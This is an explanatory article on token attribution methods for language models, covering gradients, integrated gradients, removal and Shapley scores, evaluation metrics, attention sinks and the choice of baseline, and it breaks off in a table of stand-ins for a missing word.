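# Why token-level attribution breaks down for reasoning and decisions in large language models

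## What is token attribution, and how did it pass from image classifiers to language models?

Token attribution is a group of methods that explain a language model's output by scoring how much each input token contributed to it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user chooses which output to explain. A positive score means that a token made that output more likely, and in many methods a negative score means that it made the output less likely. Users usually see the scores as coloured shading on the text. Developers use them to find out why a model gave a wrong answer, or whether a detail such as a person's sex influenced a prediction.

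Most of these methods are older than the language models people now apply them to. Researchers developed them in the 2010s, largely while working on image classifiers, and the methods worked there partly because of properties of the classifiers.

### How a language model turns text into probabilities

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Many words stay whole, but *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can split into "sp" and "ending". The network then represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and every later step is arithmetic on these lists.

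The network is usually a transformer, a stack of layers in which an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out the calculation. A layer multiplies the token vectors by three learned matrices to get queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

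where $d$ is the length of a query vector. The softmax turns each row of numbers into weights that add up to one, so every position receives a weighted average of the value vectors. In a model that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

At the end of the stack, the network produces one raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A second softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p(v) = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. By the chain rule of probability, which Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, make the basis of their own method, the probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities. In logarithms the product becomes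 a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the response token at step $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the generated prefix, which is everything the model wrote before step $t$. A log-probability of 0 means the token is certain, and a drop of about 0.7 halves the probability.

Many current models write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the full text into input tokens, reasoning tokens (the chain of thought) and output tokens. There can be thousands of reasoning tokens for an answer of a few words.

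### The image-classifier setting

Image classifiers of the 2010s took one picture and returned a probability for each class on a fixed list. An attribution method distributed one of those probabilities, usually the highest, over the pixels as a heat map.

ResNet50, a popular image classifier, reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep. To locate the evidence for the cow, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) repeatedly hides random parts of the photograph and gives each pixel the average "cow" probability over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible. The resulting heat map highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko suspect that the training data contained few black sheep, which gives anyone trying to repair the classifier a place to start.

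Image classification makes attribution much easier. The photograph is complete before the classifier starts, and none of the classifier's output is fed back in as input. There is one obvious number to explain. Pixel values are continuous, so a half-dimmed photograph is still a photograph, and it makes sense to ask how the output changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter. There is also an obvious image to represent the absence of content. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the all-black image. It is a valid input, and the classifier gives it a score close to zero for any object.

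These assumptions hold less well for text. Words are discrete, so a sentence can't contain something halfway between "sheep" and "cow". For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding as the baseline, which they concede isn't a valid input. A language model also produces a series of probability distributions as it generates text, each computed from text that the model has partly generated.

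### The main families of methods

The target $f(x)$ is the number to be explained, such as the log-probability of one output token, and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Some methods compare the real input with a baseline $x'$, which represents "no information".

**Gradients.** The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the target changes when the embedding of token $i$ changes very slightly. An embedding has thousands of components, so the method has to merge thousands of derivatives into one score. It can take their overall size or multiply them by the embedding itself:

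$$\text{gradient norm}_i = \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right\|, \qquad \text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes sense for a linear model, where the gradient is the coefficient, and coefficient times value is exactly what a feature adds to the total. Networks are not linear, and Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem this causes with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. It climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so its product with the input is also zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

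**Integrated gradients.** Integrated gradients (IG) is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

This formula treats each component of an embedding separately, and the token's score is the sum over its components. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is one half, the distance is 2, and the score comes out at 1, which is right. In general the scores obey an identity called completeness:

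$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the target, so users can add them up over a phrase or a paragraph. It also lets users check the calculation. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and if the scores don't add up to the known total, the user needs more steps.

**Removal.** Removal methods need no calculus. They take a token out, run the model again and record the difference:

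$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Methods differ in how they remove a token. Some delete it or replace it with a padding token. ReAGent (2024) substitutes plausible alternatives proposed by a second model. Shilpika and colleagues average over every token that could have stood in that position, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it. LIME, a related method, masks many random subsets of the input, fits a linear model to the results, and uses the coefficients as scores.

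**Shapley values.** Removing one token at a time misses interactions. If two tokens carry the same information, either one can go without much effect, and both get low scores. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging a token's marginal contribution over all the orders in which one could add the tokens to the baseline:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

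Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, and $f(S)$ is the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, but completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so they can differ from IG on the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. IG attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path, while Shapley splits it equally between the two variables. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

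**Relevance propagation.** Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it backwards through the network, layer by layer. In its basic form, a unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ shares it among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. Bias terms aside, the total stays the same from one layer to the next. AttnLRP, the version for transformers, adds rules for the softmax and for the normalisation steps. A price of this approach, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, is that two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different scores, because the rules follow the wiring.

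*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to comparing two inputs. It runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the tokens under study masked. In the backward pass, it replaces each gradient with the slope of the line between the two observed points. For the flat function above, that slope is $(1-0)/(2-0) = 0.5$, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 again gives 1. The scores add up to the change in the log-probability of the whole response between the two runs.

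**Attention-based scores.** A model computes attention weights whenever it runs, and many people have read them as explanations. Each set of weights covers only one layer, so attention rollout multiplies them across layers, $\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\tilde{A}^{(\ell-1)}$, where $A^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$ after a correction for residual connections, which carry a token's vector past a layer unchanged. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes describe rollout as a quick linear approximation to a nonlinear network. Information Flow Routes (IFR) also takes into account the vectors that attention moves. It scores a contribution $z$ to a vector $y$ by how much $y$ would shrink without it, $\max(0, \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1)$.

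The costs differ enormously. The table gives them for one target and a prompt of $n$ tokens.

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward-and-backward pairs; 100 to 1,000 for a translation model |
| Removal, one token at a time | $n + 1$ forward |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^n$ forward |
| Shapley values, sampled | about $n$ forward for each sampled order |
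| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeltaTrace | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward |

For methods that handle one output token at a time, these figures grow in proportion to the length of the response. Pan and colleagues estimate that IG can take more than ten hours to explain a single response of 5,000 tokens. When they apply removal methods to long prompts, they mask whole sentences and give every token in a sentence the same score. This makes the methods 20 to 50 times faster, but the scores can't distinguish between tokens in the same sentence.

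Attribution methods use many different definitions, so some disagreement is inevitable. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as an absent feature and what the input is compared with. They argue that a score is meaningful only relative to those choices.

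### A removal example with invented numbers

The example prompt, "Dave lives in Palm Coast and is a lawyer. His hobby is", is adapted from Miglani and colleagues, and the target is the log-probability of "golf" as the next word. We "remove" the city by changing it to Seattle, and the job by changing it to doctor. The log-probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Log-probability of "golf" (invented) | Probability |
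|---|---|---|
| Palm Coast, lawyer | −1.2 | 0.30 |
| Seattle, lawyer | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| Palm Coast, doctor | −1.6 | 0.20 |
| Seattle, doctor | −3.5 | 0.03 |

The removal score of the city is $-1.2 - (-2.3) = 1.1$, and that of the job is $-1.2 - (-1.6) = 0.4$. Replacing both at once produces a drop of 2.3, which is 0.8 more than the sum of the two scores, 1.5. The gap arises because each fact can partly substitute for the other, so each matters more when the other is gone.

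Shapley values recover the missing part. The city contributes 1.1 when the prompt says lawyer and 1.9 when it says doctor, an average of 1.5. The job contributes 0.4 with Palm Coast and 1.2 with Seattle, an average of 0.8. The two averages add up to 2.3, as completeness requires. Both methods rank the city first, but it is nearly three times as important as the job under removal and less than twice as important under Shapley. Both results are correct, because removal measures the effect of changing one fact while everything else stays the same, whereas Shapley divides up the effect of changing everything.

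### How researchers grade the scores

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it agrees with what people would have marked as the reasons. Shilpika and colleagues credit ERASER, a 2020 benchmark, with establishing the distinction for language. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, as Petsiuk and colleagues show with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a faithful heat map highlights the road, and it then scores lower when compared with a box that a human drew around the car.

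Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion test, which needs no human judgement. It removes the highest-scored parts of the input first and tracks how quickly the probability of the original output falls. A faster fall indicates a better ranking. The insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the highest-scored parts first. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes deletion in its definition of faithful attribution, under which removing higher-ranked tokens should make the response's likelihood drop more rapidly. For language models, the test usually masks the prompt in 20 steps and recalculates the likelihood of the model's original response after each one. Masked prompts are unlike ordinary text, which makes the results of any such test harder to interpret.

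Papers on language models report the result under the name RISE, after the 2018 paper, where it was the name of the random-masking method. With $x^{(k)}$ for the prompt after step $k$ of $N$, and $f$ now standing for the probability of the response,

$$\mathrm{RISE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

A lower average is better. In the golf example, deleting the city first leaves probabilities of 0.10 and then 0.03, an average of 0.065. Deleting the job first gives 0.20 and then 0.03, an average of 0.115, so the ranking with the city on top scores better. Liang and colleagues also rescale the curve so that the full prompt counts as 1 and the fully masked prompt as 0.

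RISE looks only at the order of the tokens. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also looks at the size of the scores, through a penalty:

$$\mathrm{MAS} = \mathrm{RISE} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big| f\big(x^{(k)}\big) - r_k \big|,$$

where $r_k$ is the share of the total attribution that belongs to tokens still in place. If the method is good, the probability and the remaining share should run down together. With the city gone, the rescaled probability in the example is 0.26, and the job's removal score is 0.27 of the total, so the penalty at that step is close to nothing. The published formulas do not quite agree. Pan and colleagues print theirs with the share already removed, while Liang and colleagues use the remaining share, as does *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on image classifiers. The remaining share is the version that fits the purpose, since the removed share rises while the probability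 falls.

Recovery rate is simpler, but it works only where somebody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers hide a sentence such as "The special magic number for X is Y" in a long stretch of irrelevant essays and ask the model for the number. They then count how many of the planted tokens rank among the top 10% of input tokens by score:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{|\,\text{top-scored tokens} \cap \text{planted tokens}\,|}{|\,\text{planted tokens}\,|}.$$

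Liang and colleagues call the same quantity recall and allow up to 30% of the tokens on the harder tasks.

### From class labels to generated text

The move to language began early, when Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a classifier that gave each question one label, the type of answer it called for. The classifier correctly associated "how many" with numeric answers, but it had learned to associate the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions. The researchers also applied IG to a translation system, one output token at a time, and found that the German "und" was attributed mostly to "and" and "Morgen" mostly to "morning". Translation suits the method because most output words have a counterpart in the source sentence.

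Two software libraries then made the methods available for generated text. Miglani and colleagues describe the version of Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, that added functions for language models. The user chooses the units to score, which can be words, phrases or whole sentences, and a replacement for each. By default the target is the model's most likely response. If the user supplies a response, the target is the summed log-probability of its tokens. In their full version of the Palm Coast prompt, with sampled Shapley values, the city scored 1.08 towards golf and the job 0.76. "Dave" and "His" scored positive for golf and negative for cooking, which looks like a stereotype the model learned in training. In a second experiment, they placed four labelled film reviews before a new, favourable one. All four lowered the model's confidence in the answer "Positive". The one that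 lowered it most was itself labelled "Positive", and the scores do not explain why.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) later extended LIME and the Shapley-based SHAP methods to generative language models by adding functions it calls scalarizers. These functions turn a piece of output text into a number that LIME and SHAP can explain.

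The other library is Inseq. Its paper, *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), describes how attribution for text generation differs from attribution for classification. Attribution for a classifier gives one score per input token, while attribution for a generated sequence gives a matrix that scores the effect of every input token on every output token. Each new output token also becomes an input for the next step. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks a model whether 3 + 3 equals 6, and the model writes "yes" followed by the marker that ends the text. The scores attribute that marker to the "yes", which is not in the question.

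## What exactly is being explained when a model writes many tokens?

Once a model's own tokens are fed back as input, "which input tokens explain the output?" covers several different questions, and the same method applied to the same text can give a different attribution map for each. For example, a model that answers a simple question with "yes" usually stops there, so it is correct to attribute the end marker to the "yes", but this doesn't help a user who wants to know which words of the question led to the answer.

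*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists the choices that determine what a set of attribution scores explains. Nguyen works at Guide Labs, which builds language models meant to be interpretable by design, including the one announced in *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026). The company benefits if people distrust explanations of ordinary models, which is a reason to compare Nguyen's measurements with other people's.

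### Five choices behind every score

Nguyen calls a full set of choices an Attribution Contract and writes it as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{E})$, which spells SCOPE. A language model leaves much more to decide than an image classifier does.

| Choice | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$, the score | Usually the log-probability of a class | Logit, probability or log-probability |
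| $\mathcal{C}$, what stays fixed | Nothing | Nothing, the generated prefix or the whole response |
| $\mathcal{O}$, the output | The class | One token, a span or the whole response |
| $\mathcal{P}$, the generative process | One pass from input to output | Token by token, or by gradual refinement |
| $\mathcal{E}$, the eligible features | The pixels | The prompt, the generated prefix or both |

The target includes both the score and the output. Here, a "fixed" token stays in the model's input at its real value. The method never masks it or fades it towards the baseline, so it receives no attribution score, but its internal representation can still change. Liang and colleagues fix the response tokens in this way, and the model's hidden states at those positions still shift when the prompt is masked.

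The process matters because some models don't write from left to right. A masked-diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a user can ask which pass determined that answer. The attribution must then treat the passes as the features to score, so masking a word of the prompt would not answer the question.

### One translation, three settings

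Nguyen's main example is the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."*, to which the model replies "Le chien est noir". Nguyen uses integrated gradients (IG) throughout.

| Setting | Output | Eligible tokens | Where the scores go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | "noir" | Prompt and prefix | Mostly to "Le chien est" |
| Prompt only, prefix fixed | "noir" | Prompt | Mostly to "black" |
| Whole span | "Le chien est noir" | Prompt | Across the prompt, for all four words together |

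Completeness shows how the settings differ. Let $f(x, y_{<t})$ be the score of "noir" given the prompt $x$ and the prefix $y_{<t}$, with a dash for the baseline version of each. In the next-token setting, the scores add up to

$$f(x, y_{<t}) - f(x', y'_{<t}),$$

and with the prefix fixed they add up to

$$f(x, y_{<t}) - f(x', y_{<t}).$$

Both maps are correct, but the first total exceeds the second by $f(x', y_{<t}) - f(x', y'_{<t})$, which is the prefix's effect without a prompt. "Le chien est" already narrows the next word to something a dog can be, and "black" then determines the colour.

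For the whole span, with log-probability as the score, the total is

$$\sum_t \big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})\big].$$

The IG score for a sum is the sum of the IG scores for its terms. A prompt token's score for the span is therefore the sum of its scores for the four words, each computed with the prefix fixed. Part of the score for "dog" can come from "chien", and part of the score for "black" can come from "noir".

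Fixing the prefix leaves out the prompt's influence through earlier output tokens. French uses "noir" and not "noire" here because "chien" is masculine, and "chien" appears because the prompt says "dog". Both prompt-only settings give "dog" no credit for this indirect effect on "noir", since "chien" stays in place even when "dog" is changed. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) criticizes prompt-only scores for this reason and passes credit back through the earlier output.

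A user might also want to know what the model would have written if the prompt had been different. The settings above can't be used to find this out, because they rescore the original response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose a method that needs only the model's text. They change part of the input, let the model write a new response, and measure how similar it is to the original. Input rankings based on similarity differed clearly from those based on log-probability. In tests that removed the top-ranked parts first, the log-probability rankings held up best across different measures of change. But when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of summaries, significantly more of them judged a similarity-based version to be the more faithful one. Their judgments measure perceived faithfulness, and the two versions address different questions.

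### How much of the score goes to the model's own words

Nguyen measured the split on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model answered the first 120 questions in the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, using at most 16 tokens per answer. Nguyen then used IG with an all-zero baseline to attribute each answer token's logit to all the tokens before it.

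| Part of the input | Share of attribution mass |
|---|---|
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | 10% |
| Template tokens (markers for turns and the start of text) | 36% |

Attribution mass is the sum of the scores' absolute values. Two tokens with scores of +2 and −2 have a combined mass of 4 but no net effect, so 29% of the mass does not mean 29% of the reason for the answer.

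The biggest share of attribution went to tokens with no content. Nguyen reports that much of it fell on the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which marks the start of the text, and explains this by the token's role as an attention sink.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of attention but contributes little content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within a layer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes receives 20 to 50% of all attention.

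The usual explanation is that softmax makes attention weights add up to one, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because it is always present and every later position can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token can attend only to itself. Its internal states are therefore the same in every text that begins with the same marker and can't carry any information about the question.

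Other fixed markers can play the same role. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) examines a translation model in which the end-of-sentence marker absorbs about 83% of the attention from the output to the source, while content words receive about 12%.

Researchers still disagree about what causes attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to massive activations, a few extremely large values that appear in the first token's representation at one particular layer, and argues that the softmax is not the cause. But the link between these values and sinks may be looser. In experiments in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), one design change halved the largest values and another cut them by 60%, but neither clearly reduced the attention on the first token. Large values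 remained in both cases, so the experiments don't rule out the massive-activation account. Sinks can also form at later positions, for instance on dull patches of an image, and some carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which sinks encode global information that affects the output.

Replacing BOS with zeros disturbs every head that attends to it, which changes the output. IG therefore correctly gives BOS a large score, but that score is unrelated to what the user asked. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which traces influence between neurons, ignores attribution to BOS in all its experiments. Choosing which features are eligible for attribution changes the percentages. Without the template tokens, Nguyen's split becomes 45% for the generated prefix, 39% for the question and 16% for the system prompt.

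### The prefix gains as the answer grows

The first token of an answer has no prefix, so the prefix's share of the attribution starts at zero. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how that share changed in an English–French translation model, using a version of relevance propagation in which all shares are positive and add up to one. Across 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length, the source sentence's share fell as the translation proceeded, with a sharp extra drop at the end-of-sentence marker. Voita and colleagues expected the decline because a longer prefix makes it clearer which source words to use next, while the model has to do more to keep the sentence fluent.

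Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, found the same trend in Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model. They sampled five answers for each of 40 prompts and scored internal features by their position in the text. The generated text's share of the score equalled the prompt's at around the 25th token of the answer, and by the 30th it was about 55%.

These studies use different methods and units, so their percentages aren't comparable, but their results point in the same direction. Nguyen's 29% comes from answers of 16 tokens or fewer and probably underestimates the figure for longer ones. After thousands of reasoning tokens, the prompt's direct share could be very small.

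### Why the ranking changes as well

Nguyen repeated the measurement with the prefix fixed, which took the prefix out of the ranking and also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The new ranking of these tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, where 1 means the rankings are identical. On average, the two rankings shared 56% of their top five tokens.

An invented function shows how this can happen. Let $b$, $p$ and $r$ stand for "black", the prefix and "French", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let the score of "noir" be

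$$f = b\,p + 0.7\,r.$$

When IG fades all three together, "black" and the prefix split the credit for their product and get 0.5 each, so "French" ranks first among the prompt tokens with 0.7. When the prefix is fixed at 1, "black" gets all the credit for the product and scores 1, while "French" stays at 0.7. The order reverses because only "black" interacts with the prefix.

Nguyen then returned to the next-token setting and changed only the score.

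| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The last row looks odd. Log-probability is a monotone function of probability, which means that one always rises when the other does, and both put the possible output tokens in the same order. Input tokens are another matter, because their scores depend on gradients. If $z_v$ is the logit of vocabulary token $v$, $p_v$ its probability and $y$ the token the model chose, then

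$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_i} - \sum_v p_v \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_y}{\partial x_i} = p_y\,\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial x_i}.$$

The first equation separates the logit from the log-probability. An input token that raises every logit by the same amount does not affect the model's behaviour, so it gets no credit when we attribute the log-probability, but it does get credit when we attribute the logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to all logits can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities.

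Even a constant offset in the logits distorts relevance propagation. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, so the method distributes an arbitrary offset over the input. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary avoids this. With IG, a constant offset cancels between the input and the baseline, but a shift that varies with the input doesn't. Nguyen's mass split uses the logit, so part of it may reflect such input-dependent shifts.

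The second equation can't by itself explain the gap between probability and log-probability. At any one input, the factor $p_y$ is the same for every input token, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the same reasoning to show that two measures of a model's uncertainty give one ranking under plain gradients. IG, however, adds up gradients along a path, and $p_y$ changes on the way:

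$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 p_y(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Attributing the probability instead of the log-probability gives more weight to gradients where the answer is already likely. Suppose token A alone raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.1 in the first half of the path, and token B alone raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the second half. In log-probability, A scores $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ and B scores $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. In probability, A scores about 0.1 and B scores 0.8. The choice of score therefore determines whether the token that made the answer plausible (A) or the one that made it the most likely (B) looks more important.

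For whole responses, log-probability is the sensible default, since it adds up over tokens and doesn't change when all logits shift equally. But it explains only the token the model happened to write. Liu and colleagues asked LLaMA-3.2 3B to translate Dante's *Inferno*. For "mondo", the model was nearly certain of "world". One longer phrase had several good translations, so a score for any single word would explain an arbitrary choice among them. Their Fisher Scope identifies the input tokens that would most change the model's whole distribution over next words. Fisher Scope and a third score, for the model's confidence, beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 tests that removed tokens.

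Nguyen's correlations come from one method on one model. IG scores for that model often don't add up to the total that completeness requires, because the model can switch sub-networks along the path. Some of the reordering may therefore be numerical error, and running the same setting with two different step counts would show how much. The equations hold either way, but how far the rankings diverge in other models is unknown.

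### The self-attribution fallacy

A developer finds a fact in a model's summary that does not appear in the source document. The developer runs an attribution method on the word that states this fact, with the document and the summary up to that point as input. Most of the attribution falls on the words just before that word, and little falls on the document. These scores do not establish that the document had nothing to do with the error, or that the model's own text caused it.

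Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, which means using next-token scores to answer a question about the prompt. The map correctly shows which tokens helped predict the next one. To find out which part of the document led to the error, the developer has to attribute the invented words to the document alone, holding the earlier part of the summary fixed. Suppose the document describes a merger planned for spring, but the summary puts it "in April". The next-token map may highlight "in", while the document-only map can highlight "spring". The first result would lead the developer to examine how the model generates text, and the second to check a sentence in the source.

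The balance between source and prefix may still be a useful warning sign. When Voita and colleagues gave their translation model a random prefix, even a single token, the source's influence dropped sharply. *Lookback Lens* (2024) used a similar idea to build a detector that compares each head's attention to the supplied text with its attention to the model's own output. The detector did as well as one with access to all of the model's hidden states.

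Other results are less encouraging. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) found that the source's share was slightly higher when a translation model hallucinated after changes to its input. In *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), Lookback Lens had the lowest accuracy scores of the methods compared, partly because it labelled too much text as free of hallucinations.

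Many words normally depend on the prefix, so this dependence alone does not identify invented content. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) finds that linking words such as "the" and "which" depend mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, and that invented content shows the same pattern. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the scores by part of speech before looking for errors. In one of its examples, a response is more likely to be hallucinated when the retrieved documents contribute little to its nouns. Such a detector can flag a suspicious noun, but the developer still needs the document-only setting to trace it to a passage.

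## What should a word be compared with when text has no blank input?

Removal scores and integrated gradients (IG) scores both come from comparing the real input with one in which something is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this idea to the way people assign blame, which is to imagine the situation without the suspected cause. It is easy to imagine a blank photograph, but text has no equivalent. Taking a word out of a prompt produces another text, and the score depends on which text is used for the comparison.

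### What a baseline has to do

Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline should carry no signal of its own and should give a model output close to zero. The scores then add up to roughly the whole output, so users can read them as shares of it. A near-zero output isn't enough by itself, because someone could very slightly alter a photograph of a microscope until the classifier's score for "elephant" was zero. If we used that picture as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the scores would partly reflect the microscope.

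A black image meets the second condition only roughly. IG multiplies each averaged gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that is already black gets a score of zero, however the classifier uses it. In the photograph where one black sheep led a classifier to report a cow, IG with a black baseline could give no credit to the blackest pixels. A white baseline would give no credit to white pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues note that random noise also contains no objects, and they prefer black partly because it may produce cleaner pictures of edges, which concerns how the map looks rather than whether it is right.

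Sundararajan and colleagues stated the first condition for outputs between 0 and 1, so it needs rewriting for language models that are scored by log-probability. A log-probability of zero means certainty, so with a baseline that scored near zero, the model would already give the answer. The sensible equivalent is a baseline that makes the answer improbable. This is a weak test because a vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens, and almost any meaningless input makes one particular token improbable.

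### One input, three baselines

The function $f = x_1x_2$ shows how much attribution depends on the choice of comparison input. At the real input, $(2, 3)$, the output is 6. The gradient is $x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_1$ with respect to $x_2$.

From the baseline $(0,0)$, the path runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3.$$

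The scores add up to 6, which equals $f(2,3) - f(0,0)$.

From $(1,0)$, the path runs through $(1+\alpha, 3\alpha)$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 1.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 (1+\alpha)\,d\alpha = 4.5.$$

The total is again 6, and $f(1,0)$ is again 0.

From $(2,0)$, only $x_2$ moves:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 0\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\,d\alpha = 6.$$

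The total is 6 once more.

All three baselines give an output of zero and satisfy completeness, so neither check distinguishes them. But the score of $x_1$ falls from half the output to zero, depending on the baseline. With the third baseline, $x_1$ keeps its real value along the whole path, so its score is zero. A score of zero can therefore mean that the comparison never varied the feature. Nguyen uses this deliberately to keep a generated prefix fixed, using the prefix's real embeddings as its baseline.

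### Seven stand-ins for a missing word

| Stand-in | What the score compares the word with |
|---|---|
| All-zero vector | An embedding of length zero |
| Padding token | The filler that brings texts to equal length |
| Mask token | A hidden word, which the model may guess from the context |
| End-of-sequence marker | A sign that the text is over |
| Average embedding | The average entry in the vocabulary |
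| Sampled replacement | Words that could plausibly stand there |
| Attention masking | A position that no other position can read |

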